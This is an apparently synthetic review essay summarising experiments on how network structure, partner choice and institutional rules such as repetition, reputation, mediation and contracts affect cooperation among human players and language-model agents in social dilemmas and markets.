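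Suri and Watts added artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. They found that people lowered their contributions in response to low contributors as readily as they raised them in response to high ones.

The calculation isn't exact for moody players, because cooperators respond to their neighbours more than defectors do, so a cluster of cooperators could in principle help keep itself going. But *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) presents a model based on the behaviour seen in experiments, in which very different networks produced the same level of cooperation.

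### An experiment in which fixed links helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that static networks had failed to sustain cooperation in earlier experiments because cooperating brought too little benefit for its cost. In theory, the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) must exceed the number of neighbours (k) for cooperation to last. They placed people on a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60.

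In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each person had two neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round. The difference over the second half was significant (p = 0.039).

In the second experiment, 1,163 people played online for 15 rounds in groups of about 24. The researchers tested every combination of b/c and k at 2, 4 and 6, with four groups for each. Only three combinations satisfy the rule:

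| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neighbours | equal | above k | above k |
| 4 neighbours | below k | equal | above k |
| 6 neighbours | below k | below k | equal |

Where b/c was above k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other combinations it kept falling, and in the last round it was significantly lower than where b/c was above k (p = 0.002). Groups where b/c equalled k cooperated no more than groups where b/c was below k.

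A higher b/c makes cooperation more attractive on any network, so the result might not depend on neighbours. After Rand and colleagues adjusted for b/c, meeting the rule still predicted more cooperation in the last round, though only just significantly (p = 0.047). When they ran the three successful combinations with players' positions reshuffled, cooperation declined.

Cooperators also clustered together where b/c was above k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators only in the other combinations. One defector can break up a cluster, but where b/c was above k, people surrounded by cooperators switched to defection only 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other combinations.

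In groups this small, Chen's exact threshold for b/c differs from k, the number of neighbours. With 24 people, the threshold is 2.2 for two neighbours and 5.5 for four, so a b/c of 6 with four neighbours narrowly exceeds it. Groups ranged from 15 to 34 people, and at that b/c, any group of 20 or fewer with four neighbours each would not have exceeded the threshold.

### Do payoffs explain the earlier failures?

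Some earlier games have no single b and c. For these, Rand and colleagues used a generalised ratio. If a player earns T by defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect and S by cooperating against a defector, the ratio is

(P + S − R − T) / (R + S − P − T).

This ratio equals b/c in the donation game and (−17) / (−3), or about 5.67, with the Spanish students' payoffs. The table also includes two experiments from 2007, one by Cassar and one by Kirchkamp and Nagel.

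| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Ratio above k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | no |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | no |
| Grujić, Fosco and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | no |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 or 10 | only with 4 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | yes |

The payoffs can therefore explain most of the failures, but not the largest one. Konno's rule, which uses the average degree of an agent's neighbours, doesn't explain it either. For the degree distribution used in the network with hubs, that average is about 4.6, still below 5.67.

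Rand and colleagues point out that the Spanish experiment had only one group on each network and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. Kirchkamp and Nagel's players had to work out the payoffs as they played, which also encourages experimenting. These are plausible reasons for a failure, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. Clusters of cooperators can form in many separate places on a grid of 625 people, so bad luck in a single group seems an unlikely explanation.

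The rule's success is also puzzling if people don't copy successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues suggest that some people cooperate as long as they end up no worse off than if nobody cooperated. In their game, cooperating costs a player with four neighbours 40 points. If only one neighbour cooperates, the player gains 20 points overall when the benefit is 60, breaks even when it is 40, and loses 20 points when it is 20. So b/c > k is also the condition for a cooperator to gain overall when only one neighbour cooperates.

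This explanation doesn't fit the Spanish experiment, where cooperation collapsed even though a cooperator earned 7 points from one cooperating neighbour and lost nothing to the others. The rule is a reasonable guide for small rings of people, but the evidence comes from one team. In a rerun with language models, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024), cooperation was not stable.

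The structure of a fixed network may also affect cooperation. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018) reports an experiment with 2,675 people. Clustering at the start predicted cooperation when links were fixed, but not when people could change them. Suri and Watts found no such effect in fixed networks.

### What happens when people can change partners?

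*Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared four rules for changing the links between people, using 785 people in 40 networks of about 20. Links were fixed in one condition and reshuffled every round in another. In the other two, the computer picked 10% or 30% of all possible pairs each round and let one member of each pair decide whether to make or break the link. Each person made about one such decision per round at 10% and about three at 30%.

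Rand, Arbesman and Christakis report that cooperation stayed high only under the rule that let people change their links most often, and declined under the other three. People preferred to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. The benefit of cooperating was only twice its cost and people had 3.25 neighbours on average, so theory would not have predicted cooperation on a fixed network.

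In another experiment published in 2011, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann found that a chance to change one partner per round was enough to raise cooperation significantly. The two results left it unclear whether links have to change faster than some critical rate for cooperation to rise.

In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) tested a much wider range of rates at which players could change partners. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and everyone started with five partners. Players could change one, three or five links after every round, after every third round, or once in the middle of the game. They chose whom to approach or drop, whereas the computer chose in the 2011 experiments. They could drop a partner without consent but needed the other player's consent to form a new link.

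When players could change links at least every third round, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. Even one change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, raised cooperation significantly. More frequent changes raised it further, but by less with each increase, and there was no sign of a critical rate.

Cooperation was higher from the start than on fixed networks, which suggests that players anticipated the consequences of defecting. Experience may have contributed, since only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in the 94 games, an average of about 21 games each. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and adjusted for experience, but newcomers might behave differently.

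### Losing a partner as a targeted sanction

On a fixed network where each player chooses one action for all neighbours, a player who stops cooperating with a defector also hurts the neighbours who cooperate, as in a public goods game. If players can cut links, they can withdraw cooperation from the defector alone.

In Wang and colleagues' first set of payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator earned 4 points, and defecting against one earned 7. Defecting therefore gained 3 points immediately but lost 4 in every later round if the partner left and wasn't replaced. That loss outweighs the gain unless the game is about to end, which fits the collapse of cooperation in the last rounds.

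People who impose the sanction also lose little or nothing by doing so, and may even avoid further losses, so second-order free riding is less of a problem than with peer punishment.

Yet players rarely dropped defectors under these payoffs. A cooperator lost only 1 point a round to a defecting partner and could gain 4 by using the same opportunity to add a cooperator. Only 10% of link changes were deletions. Cooperators protected themselves mainly by not forming links with defectors, though they accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals.

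At the higher rates of change, nearly everyone was soon linked to everyone else. With almost nobody left to add, people could drop a defector without giving up the chance to add a new partner. But when a few people defected late in the game, cooperators still tended to defect in return instead of cutting the link, and cooperation broke down.

Wang and colleagues then raised a cooperator's loss against a defector from 1 point to 5, and made two defectors lose 1 point each instead of gaining 1. Players now saved more points by dropping a defector than they gained by adding a cooperator. Deletions rose to 22% of link changes, and in seven of nine games, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Cooperation lasted longer than under the original payoffs, although the harsher losses might have been expected to make people defect. Allowing up to 23 link changes a round produced no more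 cooperation than allowing five.

### How much freedom is enough?

Later experiments also found that some freedom to change partners increases cooperation, but more freedom doesn't always increase it further. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied 1,529 people in 90 networks in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* and found that cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people kept many partners, including defectors. When links changed too quickly, defectors reconnected to cooperators faster than cooperators could cut ties with them, and people responded by defecting.

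This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that higher rates never did harm. The difference may depend on how easily a defector can find new partners, since losing a link doesn't deter a defector who can replace it immediately.

Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, found that when people could change some of their links, they cooperated more even with partners they couldn't leave. This matters outside the laboratory, where people can rarely choose all of their colleagues or neighbours.

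Melamed and colleagues' experiment with 2,675 people tested the effect of reputations separately from the effect of being able to change links. Some participants knew everyone's past behaviour, some knew only that of their neighbours' neighbours, and some had no such information. People used reputations to choose partners, but the information had no effect on the overall level of cooperation. *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) reports that charging for such information can even reduce cooperation.

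Letting people change their links also affects how they respond to their neighbours. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that people on dynamic networks switched to cooperation about equally often whatever their neighbours did, but were still more likely to switch to defection when more of their neighbours defected. The researchers suggest that even someone surrounded by defectors has a reason to cooperate, because cooperating may attract better partners.

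People's motives still affect cooperation when partners are free to leave, even though that freedom should give selfish people a reason to cooperate too. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) classed people as selfish or prosocial, then placed them in separate and mixed networks. They found that a prosocial orientation increased cooperation.

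### Changing the links for people

Programmed agents can also increase cooperation by changing who interacts with whom. In a 2020 experiment, Shirado and Christakis studied 1,024 people in 64 networks playing a public goods game, and added simple agents that used only local information to some of the groups. When the agents intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. This worked better than adding agents that played tit-for-tat, copying a partner's last move.

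In 2023, McKee and colleagues used trial and error in simulations to train a planner, which then recommended links to make or break in groups of 16 people. Groups with the planner finished with 77.7% of people cooperating, compared with 42.8% in groups with fixed links. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the figures come from 13 and 11 groups respectively.

The planner tended to move defectors into small neighbourhoods of cooperators, rather than simply isolating them as earlier strategies had done. Conditional cooperators who had defected in response to bad neighbours would have reason to start cooperating again there, whereas in isolation they would have nobody to cooperate with. A committed free rider could exploit the cooperators, so the approach depends on most defectors being willing to change.

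## Do language-model agents cooperate more on some networks than on others?

In the Spanish experiment with 1,229 students, cooperation was almost the same on a grid as on a network with hubs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) replaced the students with language models but kept the two networks, the payoffs and the number of rounds. Each prompt told the agent to maximise its own earnings and listed what its neighbours had done and earned in the previous round. The prompt called the two choices green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. It also told agents that their neighbours were human, which the researchers say affected behaviour substantially. Agents that know they are dealing with other models might behave differently.

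### One model on a grid and with hubs

Nine open-weight models first played on the grid. They cooperated at markedly different rates despite identical incentives. Qwen3 32B cooperated most, and versions of Llama 3.1 with weakened alignment training behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 behaved most like the students, so the researchers used it for the main comparison of networks. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

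| Neighbours | Students, grid | Students, hubs | Llama 4, grid | Llama 4, hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 36.8% | 40.5% | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| Changed every round | 29.2% | 32.2% | 23.8% | 36.1% |

With fixed neighbours, Llama 4 cooperated only 2.3 percentage points more on the network with hubs. When neighbours changed every round, the gap grew to 12.3 points, while the students' gap stayed at about 3. The 12.3-point gap seems to come from a single simulation, whereas the researchers ran the fixed networks 20 times. If the larger gap is real, it probably comes from how many neighbours agents have rather than from who is linked to whom, because reshuffling the links prevents lasting clusters but still leaves hubs with more neighbours than other agents.

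Fixed neighbours didn't consistently increase cooperation either. Compared with reshuffling neighbours, keeping them fixed raised Llama 4's cooperation by about 5 points on the grid and lowered it by about 5 points on the network with hubs.

The individual agents behaved much less like the students than the averages suggest. On the grid, the students' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 7 for the copies of Llama 4. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. When the same share of neighbours cooperated, students' and agents' probabilities of cooperating next on the grid differed by an average of 39 points after a cooperative choice and 22 points after a defection.

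Replacing more of the agents with players that chose at random shrank the gap after a cooperative choice, to only 3 points when 90% of the players were random. Random players therefore reproduced this part of the students' behaviour better than Llama 4 did.

A language model that cooperates about as often as people do on average, but follows different decision rules, may not match them on another network or with other payoffs. On the ring networks used by Rand and colleagues, for example, fixed links stabilised cooperation among people but not among language models.

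### Eight agents that can change their links

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let agents change their partners. Eight agents started with $1.00 each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. After each round, agents could keep or drop a randomly selected neighbour, or link to a randomly selected stranger.

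The groups started on a scale-free network with a few hubs, a small-world network or a random network. A small-world network is a ring of near neighbours with some links moved at random, and a random network links each pair of agents with the same probability. In the table, the first figure is for groups of eight copies of one model, and the second is for groups with two copies of each of the four models.

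| Model | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 97% | 86% / 87% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% / 44% | 47% / 53% | 76% / 81% |
| Phi-3 | 32% / 28% | 40% / 31% | 43% / 37% |
| All four, mixed | 66% | 70% | 76% |

Fardnia and colleagues' conclusion that the random network dramatically improves cooperation holds for Gemma, but Phi-3 improved only modestly, Mistral had almost no room to improve, and Llama cooperated less on the random network.

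The networks also differed in density. In the mixed groups, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free one and 2.5 on the random one. An agent that can't afford to cooperate must defect. If nobody reciprocates, an agent with six neighbours, which pays $0.30 a round to cooperate, can do so only three times, while an agent with two neighbours can do so ten times. Gemma's higher cooperation on the random network may therefore be due mostly to the network's low density rather than its randomness. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, also found more mutual defection on denser networks, although their agents were not language models and learned by trial and error.

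Eight agents are too few to represent these kinds of network. Each agent can have at most seven neighbours, so with an average of 6.25, almost every pair is linked and a hub has barely more neighbours than the other agents. The differences between the networks also shrank during the game. In the mixed groups, the average number of neighbours rose to 5.75 on the scale-free network and 5 on the random one.

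One run contains 128 choices but is only one observation of the network. Fardnia and colleagues average over several runs but don't report how many there were or how much their results varied. Mistral's high cooperation and Phi-3's low cooperation are fairly convincing because they appear in all six conditions. The ranking of the networks is much less certain. The experiment also can't show whether changing partners helps, because every group could change partners.

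In the mixed groups, changing the instructions affected cooperation more than changing the starting network did. Cooperation was 65% under a neutral prompt, 89% when agents were told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when they were told to maximise society's.

### Fifty agents with assigned personalities

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used larger groups and kept the links fixed. Fifty copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds. Each agent chose separately for each neighbour, so it could single out defectors. The prompt gave every agent one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which combine four either-or traits.

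The table shows how often both agents in a pair cooperated. Each run used a different random seed, which affected the links and which personality each agent received.

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| Small-world, 50% of links moved | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
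| Scale-free | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 47.3% |

In every run, cooperation was highest when all agents had four neighbours, and this was also true in groups of 100 and 300. This suggests the network had some effect on this model, but the effect is modest. The averages differ by at most 7.5 points, while changing the seed moved the result for the first network by up to 17 points. Qiu also ran what appears to be the same scale-free set-up in a separate experiment, and cooperation was 2 to 4 points higher with the same seeds, so the gap of 1 or 2 points between the first two networks could easily be noise.

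Qiu argues that random shortcuts let defection reach distant groups of cooperators, while the tight clusters of a regular lattice contain it. The networks' clustering, which measures how often two neighbours of the same agent are also linked to each other, makes this explanation doubtful. The most cooperative network, where everyone had four neighbours, had a clustering of only 0.09, the lowest of the four networks. The first small-world network had 0.34. A ring in which everyone is linked to the nearest two agents on each side has a clustering of 0.5, so the most cooperative network was not that kind of lattice. Cooperation may instead fall when some agents have many more neighbours than others, which would fit the averages about as well, but Qiu didn't test this.

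The agents' assigned personalities affected cooperation far more than the networks did. In separate two-agent games, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. On a scale-free network, giving the five best-connected agents a caring, sociable personality raised mutual cooperation from 43.8% to 67.5%, while giving them a commanding, goal-driven personality lowered it to 28.0%. Two other random seeds produced changes in the same directions, but with one of them the caring personality raised mutual cooperation by less than 6 percentage points.

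This is mainly an effect of changing the agents. If the five hubs had ten neighbours each, they would be in up to 50 of the network's 96 pairs, so changing their instructions would directly affect about half of all games. Giving the same personalities to five poorly connected agents would show how much the hubs' position adds, but Qiu didn't report such a test.

### Who plays with whom, and who hears from whom

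Each prompt in Qiu's network experiments also included the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. When Qiu removed this summary, mutual cooperation fell to between 23% and 25% on all four networks, and the differences between them disappeared. Each pair still played the same game with the same history, so the network had affected cooperation through what agents learned about their neighbourhood.

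Network links can determine who plays with whom, who receives information from whom, or both. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) varied only who received information from whom. Four agents, each running a different model, always played one game together. Before each round, they sent a non-binding one-word message.

The game was a stag hunt. Each player earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag. Anyone who hunts a hare earns 3, and anyone who hunts the stag without the full group earns nothing. The difficulty is trusting the others to take part. Nobody gains by deserting a group that cooperates, so this isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense.

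In one version, the prompt described which messages the agent could see. In the other, the software hid the same messages without telling the agent. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag, over 20 games of five rounds each.

| Messages each agent sees | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Those of two neighbours (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The hub's only, except for the hub itself (star) | 0% | 80% |

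Missing messages alone can't explain the collapse, since groups on the ring always cooperated when they didn't know that any messages were missing. With two other line-ups of models, they did so at least 96% of the time. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who know about hidden players worry about what those players will do.

The payoffs justify only some of that worry. Hunting the stag has a higher expected payoff if the chance that all the others join is above 30%. An agent on the ring that trusts the two messages it sees should therefore hunt the stag if it thinks the remaining player is at least 30% likely to join.

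The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the restriction, because the prompts differed in other ways. The version that described the agent's view also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version left out the number of players, so an agent couldn't work out that a message was missing. Cooperation was 30 points lower with the first version even when every message was visible. Some of the collapse on the ring and the star may therefore have occurred because the question led agents to doubt that cooperating was safe.

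### A network for solving problems together

Networks can also affect groups that face no conflict of interest. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated a search task that Mason and Watts had given to people. Sixteen agents searched a grid of 101 by 101 points for the one with the highest payoff. The payoffs were hidden and lay between 0 and 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a point and earned its value. Each agent could see all earlier picks and payoffs of its three neighbours. The task poses no dilemma, because an agent that finds a good point loses nothing when others copy it.

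Mason and Watts found that people did better on networks with short paths, where a discovery needs fewer steps to reach everyone. A later study by He and colleagues tested the same eight networks with copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the ordinary prompt, path length had no clear effect. Almost every agent began at the exact centre of the grid (7,677 of 7,680 first picks), so neighbours had nothing new to tell each other.

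He and colleagues then added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, whereas the difference across the whole range of networks was under 3 points. It also gave shorter paths a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.003).

Even then, the network affected only how quickly groups improved. Its effect had disappeared by the last round because most agents had gathered in the same area. After the first round, agents with the added sentence picked a point close to a neighbour's previous pick 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. We can infer little about cooperation from a task in which good solutions spread by copying, because copying a successful neighbour in a cooperation game can mean copying a defector.

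### No general effect so far

These experiments don't establish a general effect of network structure on cooperation among language-model agents. The effect of hubs changes direction between models, so a network that helps one model cooperate may not help another. Compared with networks where everyone has four neighbours, fixed networks with hubs raised cooperation by about 2 points for Llama 4 and lowered mutual cooperation by about 7 points for Llama 3.2. In Qiu's tests of other small models, hubs raised mutual cooperation by 4 points for Gemma 3 and made no difference for Qwen 2.5. The two studies used different games and prompts, but the three small models (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5) played under the same rules.

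## Which matters more, the rules or the choice of model?

The effect of other rules, like that of hubs in a network, can depend on the model. To compare rules with models, a researcher has to run several models under several rules and separate three quantities: the average effect of the rules, the average effect of the models, and how much a rule's effect depends on the model, which statisticians call the interaction. In the two experiments that best allow this separation, the rules mattered more than the models on average, but the best rule was not the same for every model.

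### Four models in five markets

In Chupilkin's market, four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50 points, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades that gain 70 + 45 + 5 = 120 points in total. Efficiency is the share of those 120 points that the traders gain. Because both sides can gain from a trade, efficiency doesn't measure cooperation in a social dilemma.

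The five trading rules work as follows:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers accept or pass.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers accept or pass.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer, post their own or pass.
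- In bilateral bargaining, random pairs each exchange one proposal.

Each figure below is the average efficiency, in percent, of ten markets with five trading periods each.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted-bid market | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
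| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

The averages differ by up to 32 points between rules and up to 24 points between models, but the combination of rule and model also matters. The overall average is 69.8%. The double auction's average is 1.7 points higher and Gemini's is 1.0 point lower, so if the two effects simply added up, Gemini would reach 70.5% in the double auction. It reached 35.2%, and the 35-point shortfall is the interaction between that rule and that model.

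When the deviations of each kind are squared and summed over all 20 combinations, the rules account for about 32% of the total variation, the models for 22% and the interaction between them for 46%. Some of the interaction is chance, since the figure for each combination comes from only ten markets.

These shares depend heavily on which models are in the table. Without Gemini, the rules account for 59%, the models for 33% and the interaction for only 8%, so most of the interaction comes from one model with an unusual profile. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports a similar dependence on one model in a cooperation game with varying payoffs. The average effect of payoff size was significant across five models but not without Grok 4.20 (p = 0.33), although each of the other four still responded to payoff size in its own way.

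Part of the rules' effect also does not depend on how the agents behave. In bilateral bargaining, chance may pair the keenest buyer with the most expensive seller. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one, random pairing would realise only about 84% of the possible gains on average. Gemini's 81% is close to that ceiling, so its traders missed very few of the gains open to them. Claude's 33% reflects many failures to agree as well as unlucky pairings.

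A test under one rule can therefore give the wrong impression of a model. Gemini looks nearly perfect in the call market but weak in the double auction, where Claude does best. Chupilkin concludes that researchers should study combinations of model and institution, and *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* likewise calls for evaluating the "model-in-institution".

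### Rules that can make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in social dilemmas. Their six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The agents played every possible combination of partners, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions in total. There were four dilemmas:

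- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one point or put it in a pot that grows by half. Everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both get the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting by one point pays until both are at 2.
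- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't, but an investor whose partner keeps everything earns 0.

The researchers added four kinds of rule. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, partners change every round, and agents see their partner's recent record and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners too. Under mediation, players can let a mediator with a public plan decide for them. Under contracts, players agree to pay one another depending on what each does. For mediation and contracts, every agent first makes a proposal, and the group then votes.

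A score of 0 means a player earns what it would if everyone defected, and 1 means it earns what it would if everyone cooperated. The table shows average scores for all six agents.

| Rule | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
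| Reputation, partner's record | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts did best overall, but repetition beat them in the trust game. The order almost reversed in a stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a check. Agents there averaged 4.96 out of a possible 5 points when they saw their partner's record, but only 4.33 with contracts, which GPT-4o and Qwen handled badly. Like the earlier four-agent version, the stag hunt requires trust but no sacrifice. Nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so a contract is an unnecessary complication.

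The results also differ by model:

| Rule | Claude | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
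| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Scores above 1 are possible because an agent can collect payments from the others. Contracts were the best rule for every agent except Claude and GPT-4o. Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts, and its contract score is the least certain in the table.

By the same calculation as for the markets, the rules account for about three quarters of the variation in this table, the models for 7% and the interaction for 17%. But this understates the models' influence, because each score is what an agent earned against the same mix of partners, so an agent that cooperates more raises its partners' scores instead of its own. The models were also unusually alike without an added rule, when all except GPT-4o nearly always defected. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*,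 where agents also had to maximise their own earnings, Claude always contributed and Qwen never did under identical rules, so the choice of model could move cooperation from none to full.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of rule can support cooperation among selfish players. Their theorem applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. Players can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts, and under repetition or the longer form of reputation if further rounds are likely enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player could gain by changing plans at any point in the game, even after someone has departed from theirs.

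The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works for each rule:

1. Under repetition, both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Defecting gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. With an 80% chance of another round, four more rounds follow on average, so the loss is four times the gain.
2. Under reputation, a player who defects against someone in good standing gets a bad label, and others defect against players with bad labels. Defecting against a badly labelled player costs no standing. This is why agents need the longer record, since they must know whom a partner defected against.
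3. Under mediation, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating earns 2 if the other player delegates, while refusing earns at most 1.
4. Under a contract, a cooperator might collect 2 points from the other player. The payments cancel out if both cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 1.

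The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee that players will choose it, because everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four rules. The guarantees were also slightly weaker in the experiment, because agents saw only three rounds of history. For that version of repetition and reputation, the researchers prove only a Nash equilibrium.

These rules differ greatly in how much they require a player to trust others, and the scores follow that order. Under the contract in the example, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting. In a repeated game, a player who cooperates in the first round loses a point if the other defects, so cooperation requires some trust. Reputation requires more, because the next partner has to read the record and interpret it in the same way.

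Evidence from matching markets also fits this explanation. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that matching procedures worked more as their designers intended with language models than with people, and that giving each participant one best strategy remains a useful design principle. One weakness of mediation is that GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even after a good proposal had won the vote, whereas agents nearly always accepted the winning contract.

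The agents' own explanations support the idea that reputation was hard to use. Agents expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations under reputation, far more than under any other rule. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so nobody had a reason to build a good record. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that rules differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and turn that into a good decision. He also warns that the experiment compared particular versions of each rule. Agents might have used reputation better if they could have agreed on what counts as bad behaviour.

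Giving a model more history can also make its choices erratic. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see. With reasoning turned off, Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 100% of choices in one game when it saw no history, 0.2% when it saw one round, 99.3% with three rounds and 0% with five. No sensible strategy produces that pattern. In another game, the same model almost always cooperated, however many rounds it saw.

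Fixed partners increase cooperation among some agents but not others. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones, but most of the language models did not respond to the change.

### What happens when successful models spread

Users may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six agents, then increasing the shares of those with higher earnings and reducing the others over 1,000 steps. They left out reputation because its results don't allow this calculation.

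| Rule | Average score, equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

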